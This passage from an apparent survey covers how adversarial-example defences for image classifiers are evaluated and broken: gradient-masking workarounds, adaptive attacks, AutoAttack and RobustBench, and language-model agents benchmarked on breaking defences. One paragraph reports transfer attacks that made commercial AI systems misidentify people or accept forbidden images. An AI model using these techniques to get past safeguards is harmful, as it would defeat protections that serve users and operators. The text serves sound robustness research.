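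A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, re-tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defence was used alone, and broke the seventh partly, reducing accuracy to 55%. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce either one's accuracy below its claimed level.

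Defenders responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defences. Most had already faced some kind of adaptive attack, though at least three of the papers included no explicit adaptive evaluation. All thirteen fell well short of their claimed robustness under attacks that needed no new techniques, and the researchers behind twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

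The table gives examples from 2018 and 2020. Datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the numbers are only comparable within a row.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
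| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model first | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Takes a vote among many two-way classifiers | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to make different mistakes | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | Blends the image with others and averages the predictions | 57% | 43.9% |

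Adding these defences to adversarial training barely improved robustness and sometimes reduced it. In the comparison with thermometer encoding, adversarial training alone reached about 50% accuracy under attack, against 30% for the two combined. In the comparison with Mixup Inference, adversarial training alone reached 42.5%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the harm to the attack used during training. If that attack rarely finds images that fool the defended model, the model learns little from them and has no protection against a better attack.

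### How defences hide the gradient, and how attackers recover it

Thermometer encoding masks the gradient by making the network's input change in jumps. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 doesn't change the code, but raising it past 0.70 changes the seventh digit to 1. The encoding's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an ordinary gradient-based attack can't use it.

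Athalye and colleagues got round such blocked steps by replacing them with a differentiable function that behaves roughly like them, but only when working backwards to find the gradient. The attacker still runs the image forward through the real defence to get the network's actual output. For thermometer encoding, a gentle ramp replaces each jump.

Many defences instead clean the image before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression. If the cleaning step g changes the image only slightly, then g(x) ≈ x and its slope is roughly 1, so the attacker can leave it out of the backward calculation altogether:

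$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the plain network's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward run must still use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for the defence in both the forward and backward runs, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

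Randomness hides the gradient differently. If a defence resizes each image at random, the gradient from one run describes only that run's resizing, and a step that helps there may do nothing the next time. The attacker needs the gradient of the average result over all the random choices t, which equals the average of the individual gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

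An attacker can overcome a randomised defence by running it several times at each step and averaging the measured slopes. If the true slope for one pixel is 1 and a single run measures it with a random error of standard deviation 5, one run gives the right sign only about 58% of the time. Averaging 100 runs cuts the error to 0.5 and gives the right sign about 98% of the time. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible" and tested a small fixed set instead. Averaging over fresh choices at each step reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the defended model was wrong in all ten runs.

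k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that doesn't rely on randomness, sets all but the largest signals in a layer to zero, so a small change in the image can alter which signals survive and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by estimating an overall slope from how the output changed across 20,000 small perturbations of the image.

Gradients can also vanish in long computations. If a defence processes the image in 100 successive steps and each passes back nine-tenths of the gradient, less than 0.003% of it reaches the pixels. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system partly for this reason, but the stand-in avoids the problem because the gradient no longer has to pass back through the long computation.

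Defense-GAN, the one ICLR defence that was only partly broken, replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that its image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce digits that fooled the classifier. A perfect version would pass these through unchanged and so have 0% accuracy. The real version searches imprecisely, which often disrupted the attack by accident. A second attack, which used a stand-in for the search step, worked 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy may therefore owe more to the imprecise search than to the idea behind the defence.

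### Choosing a loss that matches the defence

A perfect gradient doesn't help an attacker who is maximising the wrong quantity. Carlini and Wagner encountered this problem with a detector based on dropout. The detector ran each image through the network 30 times, with different parts switched off each time, and rejected the image if the answers varied too much.

The first attack treated "attacked image" as an eleventh class and looked for images that the combined system would put in one of the other ten. The detector still caught 60% of these images because it measured variation in the network's final probabilities, while the attack worked on the raw scores from which the network computes those probabilities. The two quantities were on different scales, and no single weighting balanced them.

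The successful attack dropped the variation measure. Carlini and Wagner took several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for one image that pushed all of them towards the same wrong label. When every version agrees, the variation is small. This worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the image had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. The first attempt alone would have made it look far stronger than it was.

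Tramèr and colleagues tested a related detector in 2020. It added noise to an image and checked how much the network's scores changed. It could detect images from ordinary attacks because their scores changed either more or less than a clean image's would. The tailored attack avoided detection by choosing a clean image from another class and altering the original until its scores matched that image's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 17%, and to 0% once the attack also averaged over the noise.

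An attack can also fail because its goal is harder than necessary. One defence had a separate detector for each class but used only the detector for the class it predicted. Its creators tested it with an attack designed to fool every detector at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, so they had to fool only that class's detector, and kept whichever class worked best for each image. This reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

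### Ensemble Diversity, from claim to break

Ensemble Diversity trains several networks together, with a penalty when their predictions are too alike, in the hope that an image that fools one network will not fool the others. Its creators reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget.

The defence changes only how the networks are trained, so Tramèr and colleagues saw no reason to expect gradient masking. They looked instead at how the original attacks had been run. The several attacks were close variants of one another, and each took ten steps of one-tenth of the budget. Starting from the original image, a pixel value could therefore reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps went in the same direction. One step in the wrong direction would leave it at 80% of the budget.

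The re-test then proceeded in stages:

1. Tripling the step size brought accuracy from 48% to 26%.
2. Running 250 steps instead of ten brought it to 10%.
3. Trying the attack three times on each image brought it to 7%.
4. Using a different kind of attack on the images that were left brought it to 0%.

The attack in the last stage did not exist when the defence came out. The first three stages account for 41 of the 48 points, and they only used better settings for an attack the defence's creators already had. Very little of the break therefore depended on insight into the defence. The creators would have found the problem if they had doubled the number of attack steps and checked whether accuracy dropped.

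### The multi-resolution ensemble and a faulty re-test

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more elaborate defence. The network receives the same picture at four resolutions, from 32×32 pixels down to 4×4, with random noise and shifts added. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers score the possible labels. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores by taking one of the higher scores for each label instead of the average, so that an attacker cannot succeed by producing an extreme score at a single layer.

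"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, under AutoAttack, a standard automated suite of attacks. The attacks had the usual budget of 8/255, and the network had no adversarial training. Attacks on the network also tended to produce recognisable pictures of the target class, which researchers had previously seen in models that really were robust.

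Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained their own copies of the defended model from the public code. Under AutoAttack, these models were 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Before designing a new attack, the researchers tested AutoAttack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a nearby altered version with a different label. AutoAttack found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support the claim that the defence was robust.

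Their main step was to attack a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then test the resulting images on the real model. The table shows how accuracy fell on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

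Combining this with a second attack gave 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from 100 test images, so the choice of images alone creates an uncertainty of about three percentage points. That is far smaller than the drop of around 50 points on CIFAR-10.

The first version of this re-test wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the mistake. Each round of the attack started from the previous round's altered image and measured the 8/255 budget from that image instead of the original. When Fort reran the code, the largest change grew from 8/255 in the first round to 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 in the next three. After all twenty rounds, it could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected their results. They now save the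 altered images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the originals.

Fort also reported that a stronger version of the model had more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. He called this figure preliminary, and he helped create the defence, so a better attack might well lower it. Even if it holds, it is less than half of the original 48%.

His other objection is to the budget itself. When he showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of possible labels, most people agreed with the network's wrong answer, seeing a house as a road, for example. If changes of 8/255 can alter what people see, some of the "successful" attacks did not cause mistakes. Two small images and a restricted choice of labels are weak evidence for this, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own attacked images showed recognisable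 changes.

Coding errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini examined SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference, and found that a bug in its evaluation code was masking the gradients. Correcting one line reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's creators then added a new component, which contained a second bug. Correcting one more line reduced accuracy to below the baseline.

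### Which defences get re-tested

Researchers choose which defences to attack, so a long list of broken ones does not show what share of all defences would break. The ICLR study comes closest to giving a rate, because it covered every accepted paper that met a stated rule. Seven of the nine defences it covered from that year's conference fell short of their claims. The rule excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, but included a detection method whose creators said they had not meant it as a defence. Carlini and Wagner also had little room to pick easy targets, because they took their detectors from the first seven papers on the subject.

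Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences by hand so that each would illustrate a different idea. Where they expected two to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they had selected, so they did not hide any failed attacks. Their result shows that a wide variety of ideas had failed despite peer review and better testing, but it doesn't show that every defence published around 2020 would fail.

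Re-tests of a single defence are harder to interpret. Failed attacks give researchers less to publish than successful ones, so the published record probably overstates how often such attacks succeed. However, all thirteen defences and all nine from ICLR had convinced expert reviewers, and defences that did not pass review may be weaker. Many defences have never faced a serious outside attack, so the lack of a published break is little evidence that they are robust.

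Adversarial training is the main defence whose claims held up. It was in the ICLR sample, and the same attackers tested it. Some other defences kept a little of their claimed robustness. ME-Net, which randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the picture, still had 15% accuracy when re-tested. Removing the reconstruction step did not make the attack more effective, which suggests that the underlying network had become somewhat robust.

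### A protocol for testing a defence

Carlini and colleagues turned the common failures into a checklist, which expands on Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. Its main items, with the reason for each, are:

1. State the threat model precisely enough for someone to prove the claim wrong. "90% accuracy against any L-infinity change up to 0.031 by an attacker with full access" is such a claim. A detector also needs a false-alarm rate, since catching 60% of attacks is useful if it never rejects clean images and useless if it rejects many.
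2. Attack the defence itself, with all its parts in place. Carlini compares testing only against old attacks to repairing a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places by shifting them 14 places instead. The old attack now fails, and the cipher is no safer.
3. Check that an unlimited budget brings accuracy to zero. An attacker who may change anything can replace the picture with one from another class, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. The creators of the error-correcting-codes defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of half the pixel range, where every image can become plain grey.
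4. Compare white-box attacks with black-box ones. An attacker who sees the parameters can do everything that one without them can, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. Images prepared on another network cut the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, when the supposedly stronger white-box attack had left 80%. That was a clear sign of gradient masking.
5. Report union accuracy, the worst case for each image across all attacks. Comparing attacks image by image can also expose masking, since a gradient-free attack should rarely break images that the gradient attack missed.
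6. Release the code and the trained model. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code. For the ICLR study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. Public code also let outsiders find the errors in SABRE.

The attack also needs testing. Doubling the number of steps should not change the result, random noise should do worse than a directed search, and the attack should succeed against a model already known to be weak. The multi-resolution case also needs a check that the final images are within the perturbation budget.

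Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass all these checks, while some of the strongest defences do not. A useless defence could pass because, as Tramèr and colleagues explain, for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They concluded in 2020, before AI agents could attempt the work, that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand.

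### Gradient Confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a defence that is a good test of the protocol. Many online classifiers return a probability for every label. An attacker can use these scores without seeing inside the model, by trying small changes to an image and keeping those that shrink the top label's lead over the runner-up. Gradient Confusion alters the scores before returning them, so that the changes that look most promising are not the most effective. It never changes the top label, needs no retraining, and adds about 15% to the running time.

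The clearly stated threat model covers only attackers who rely on the returned scores and can send at most 1,000 queries per image. Under these conditions, the defence reduced the success rate of Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 12.75/255.

However, the defence never changes the top label, so every altered picture that fools the original network also fools the defended one. The defence only makes such pictures harder to find. With the defence off, Square Attack found one for 99.4% of the images, so robust accuracy on those images is below 1% with or without the defence.

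An attacker can look for adversarial examples without using the model's scores. Label-only attacks use only the top label, which Gradient Confusion does not change. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on another network and does not need to query the target. Javeri and colleagues describe both kinds of attack but did not test them. Transfer attacks are a practical threat. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public image models and used the resulting images against commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make such systems misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

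Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on a network trained on ImageNet. The first averages ten outputs for the same query, and it succeeded on 24.0% of images. Averaging works against random defences, but Gradient Confusion is deterministic, so all ten outputs are identical and averaging adds no information. The second attack, Pendulum, is designed to detect and exploit regular patterns in a defence's outputs, including by reversing direction when progress stalls. It succeeded on 30.1% of images.

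Neither adaptive attack was designed around the way Gradient Confusion changes the scores. Plain Square Attack, which both extend, succeeded on 33.8% of images on the same network with an L-infinity budget and on 12.4% with an L2 budget. Javeri and colleagues do not say which budget the adaptive tests used. If it was L-infinity, both adaptive attacks did worse than plain Square Attack, which is a sign that they were poor attacks. If it was L2, Pendulum more than doubled plain Square Attack's success rate.

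The reported "worst case" of 30.1% is also only the higher of the two methods' success rates. An attacker who tried both methods on each image could have succeeded on anywhere from 30.1% to 54.2% of images, depending on how much the sets of images fooled by each method overlap. The tests do show that the two methods weaken this defence less than they weaken two rival defences, for which the corresponding figures were 36.2% and 40.5%.

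The paper's own measurements suggest that the defence slows the search without reversing it. The paper compares the direction implied by the altered scores with the true direction. The average angle between them for each image was around 25 to 28 degrees on ten CIFAR-10 images and ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees on ten ImageNet images. When the angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough step in the misleading direction still makes some progress. By the paper's theorem, an angle of 27 degrees makes a random search misjudge about 15% of very small steps.

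It is therefore unclear whether a patient attacker would eventually get through. Measuring success rates at 10,000 or 100,000 queries would help to answer this. The code is public, so outside researchers can run that test. They can also try a label-only attack and an attack that models the distortion of the scores and corrects for it.

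## Standard benchmarks and automated attacks

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, and few people do it. Croce and colleagues put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers in 2021, while the re-tests of 2018 and 2020 covered 22 defences between them. Readers of a new defence paper usually had only its creators' own tests to rely on. The evaluation checklist of 2019 helped less than its writers had hoped, because the attack's step size, loss and number of steps still had to be chosen for each defence, usually by the defence's creator.

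### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduce AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model so that evaluators don't have to choose them. The user supplies only the model, the images and the perturbation budget. The score is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks.

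Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best value differs between models. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, enough to move a pixel value from one edge of its permitted range to the other. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the step size could shrink from 16/255 to 1/255 by step 70.

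The two versions of Auto-PGD maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a network's raw scores for a picture of a cat are 10 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "fox", the probability of "cat" is about 95%. If the network's designer multiplies all its scores by 100, the network still gives every image the same label, but the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so the attack stalls, although the network is no more robust than before.

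The other version uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. After the multiplication it is −300/600, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong label at a time, and it tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

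The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the most damaging change within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is the gradient-free search that Javeri and colleagues ran against Gradient Confusion. Here it uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack for five defences, with budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
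|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

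Each attack except the DLR version fails badly on at least one of these models. The cross-entropy version barely reduces the accuracy of the level-set network, whose gradients had vanished because its scores were so large. FAB finds no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack works best. On the adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other. Across all the models tested, the DLR version was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

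Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had claimed. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the other model, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than claimed, but the defence's creators had used an attack that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The randomised defences all had lower accuracy than claimed too, after Croce and Hein changed the attacks to average over the randomness.

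Several defences whose creators had claimed record robustness turned out to be weaker than the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues. The sample may make the field look better than it is, because some researchers did not reply to requests for their models or could not supply them. Some of the original papers had also used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences mean little.

AutoAttack's score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but for a few models a certificate also gives a lower bound. On MNIST, one network had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven accuracy of at least 93.32%, so the attack can have missed at most 0.64% of the images. For a certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the two figures are 32.64% and 32.24%. AutoAttack is therefore nearly exact on these networks. But they were trained to make proofs possible, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies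 only 44.7% of clean images correctly, so these results are weak evidence of how AutoAttack performs against a defence that makes adversarial examples hard to find.

### How RobustBench admits and ranks defences

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models and publishes a ranking of the results. Croce and colleagues set up L-infinity and L2 rankings for CIFAR-10, and L-infinity rankings for CIFAR-100 (with a budget of 8/255) and ImageNet (4/255). Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, where there is no attacker and the score is an average over corruption types and severities.

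Networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks can still perform poorly on some of these corruptions. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of images in heavy fog, while three L-infinity-trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over all the corruptions, however, adversarial training helps.

The benchmark excludes three kinds of defence because no standard attack tests them reliably:

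- **Defences whose gradients are generally zero.** Gradient-free searches are usually weaker, and someone has to design a stand-in for the blocked step in each case.
- **Defences that use randomness when classifying.** Averaging over many runs often works but can fall short. The same image may also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
- **Defences that run an optimisation for each input**, as Defense-GAN does. Calculating gradients through the optimisation is difficult or very expensive.

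Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the ranking, but they prefer testing fewer defences reliably to testing more and badly overrating some. An excluded defence can still be useful. Randomised smoothing breaks the rule on randomness, but RobustBench names it as an example of a method with a real guarantee.

A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack on it. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop is a sign of gradient masking. It happened with k-Winners-Take-All, where restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once lowered the model's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

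The maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks by outsiders. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest that any accepted attack has produced, and ranks models by the second figure. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and received too few. RobustBench runs AutoAttack first, so every entry gets at least one serious test.

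The difference between the two figures decides which model leads on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse is a step added to an already trained network, which suppresses small deviations of its internal signals from their average. It seemed to improve several strong networks until an adaptive attack used the stand-in technique that had broken thermometer encoding in 2018. RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 ranking give these results:

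| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse gains one to two points under AutoAttack in every row, but under the adaptive attack every network does worse with it than without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes the MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, citing its 75.28% robust accuracy.

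### The leading scores and what they cost

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 list had no entries from after 2024. Croce and colleagues report that the leading ImageNet model in August 2025 had 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. The ImageNet attacks had half the L-infinity budget of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

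The best CIFAR-10 entries of each period show how progress slowed:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Training data beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Extra images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Extra images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

All of these models use some form of adversarial training, and much of the improvement came from larger networks and more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, produced the 2024 leader and one other network on the list. It trained both with 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The smaller network, WideResNet-82-8, reached 71.59%, and the larger, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71%.

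The numbers in these names are the network's depth in layers and its width. The number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width, so the larger network has about 4.6 times as many parameters. It also needs about 4.6 times as much computation per image, for a gain of 2.1 percentage points. If every further gain of that size required another factor of 4.6, reaching 80% would take roughly 90 times the computation per image. Two networks are far too few to establish such a trend, but they suggest that closing the gap by scaling up would take a lot of computation.

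The smaller of the two networks beat WideResNet-70-16, a 2023 network that had reached 70.69% with more than three times as many parameters. The smaller network was trained on six times as many synthetic images, so the extra data partly made up for having fewer parameters.

Nor is 100% clearly the right target, if Fort is right that some changes within the budget alter what people see.

Robust models on the leaderboard still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary classifiers. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 L-infinity models averaged 87.5%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier and about 95% for ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models averaged 93.7%, so the gap is smaller at the top of the list. On CIFAR-100, the average gap with ordinary networks of similar design was much larger, at 17.5 points. For about half the models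 in the whole study, Bunzel had to substitute a related design for an exact match. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14 points, but leaves only ten models.

### Robustness curves

A leaderboard reports accuracy at one budget, but a real attacker may make smaller or larger changes. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong and colleagues (2020) instead plotted accuracy against the budget, ε. This robustness curve starts at the model's clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because a larger budget still permits every smaller change.

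Two models can swap rank as ε grows. Each image that a model labels correctly has a smallest change that makes the model fail, and the curve shows the share of images for which that change is larger than ε. Suppose model A labels 95 of 100 images correctly with no attack, 80 under changes of up to 4/255, and 30 under changes of up to 8/255. Model B labels 85, 70 and 50 correctly under the same conditions, so it ranks below A at 4/255 and above A at 8/255.

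| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 50% |

Model A is better against an attacker limited to perturbations of up to 4/255, and model B is better against one allowed up to 8/255, so neither is more robust in general.

The accuracy curves of real leaderboard entries appear to cross in the same way. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, classifies 95.19% of clean images correctly, against 93.68% for the CIFAR-10 leader. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy is 69.71%, against the leader's 73.71%. If these figures are close to the true ones, the curves cross somewhere between 0 and 8/255, and someone who expects only very small changes might reasonably choose the lower-ranked model. Accuracy can also fall steeply just beyond a budget at which a model looks good. In Croce and Hein's tests, one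 randomised CIFAR-10 model had 48% accuracy at 4/255 and only 10% at 8/255.

Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against attack strength, for example the number of steps. If the curve is still falling at the last point, the attack was stopped too early. If it has levelled off, the attack may still be too weak, because accuracy under PGD with a poorly chosen step size also levels off, and running the attack for longer barely helps.

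A robustness curve gives more detail than a single figure, but it still overestimates robustness if the attacks used to measure it are weak. Croce and colleagues criticised this benchmark for testing only a few CIFAR-10 defences and leaving out some of the strongest attacks. In a few cases, the benchmark reported more robustness than the defences' creators had.

### Overfitting to the benchmark

Once AutoAttack became the standard test, researchers could keep adjusting a defence until it scored well, even if its robustness had not improved. This can happen unintentionally when someone tries twenty variants and publishes the one with the best score, which may be the variant AutoAttack is worst at breaking rather than the most robust one.

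MeanSparse may be a mild case, since its apparent gains disappeared under an adaptive attack. A larger discrepancy involves a defence that RobustBench's rules did not exclude. It adds a neural differential equation to an existing robust network, and it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Evaluators then ran Auto-PGD on the original network and tested the defended model on the resulting images, which lowered its accuracy to 64.20%. The original network scores 66.56%, so the defence probably added no robustness.

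For most leading entries, the two columns on the leaderboard differ by at most a few hundredths of a point. This could mean that AutoAttack is accurate for them, or that nobody has tried hard to find a stronger attack. The first explanation is more convincing for ordinary adversarial training, which has no component that obviously hides gradients and has faced many independent attacks. An unusual defence needs its own adaptive test even if AutoAttack gives no warning.

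Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. Researchers had often tested new attacks on only two well-known robust models, one of which was Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. By 2021 the three best attacks on that network were within 0.07 points of one another. Small improvements on it show little about how well an attack would work on other defences, which is one reason Croce and colleagues released more than 80 robust models for testing.

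There is less evidence that models have overfitted to the particular test images. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10, including a newly collected test set. Models that were more robust on the original images were generally more robust on the variants too.

The leaderboard's entries are also not all independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) started from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models and excluded seven that were related to two networks it already used, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. The seven were those two networks, a smaller version of each, and three models built on their trained parameters. Several high scores can therefore come from a single training run.

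### Whether software can design the tailored attack

A fixed suite of attacks cannot be adjusted for a defence it was not designed for, and there are too few human experts to adapt attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could adapt attacks instead, by giving them published defences to break.

To avoid choosing easy targets, they started with almost every paper posted to a large research archive in ten years and narrowed the collection in stages:

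1. A simple text classifier reduced 612,495 papers to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence.
3. The researchers discarded papers without public code, then selected 211 that were definitely defences and differed from one another. They kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training.
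4. They tried to run the code, and most of it did not work after several hours of effort. They could reproduce 46 papers.

The 46 papers gave 51 implementations because some proposed several defences or had more than one implementation. The failures in the last stage were mostly due to outdated software and missing instructions, and do not show that the papers were wrong. Outsiders would still struggle to check more than three-quarters of the 211 defences.

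The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google course on evaluating robustness. These are versions of real defences, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. Comparing results on the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from messy research code.

For each defence, an AI agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, and a program then measures the defence's accuracy on them. The agent can use any method. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

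In the final results, from Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Success on one set did not predict success on the other:

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

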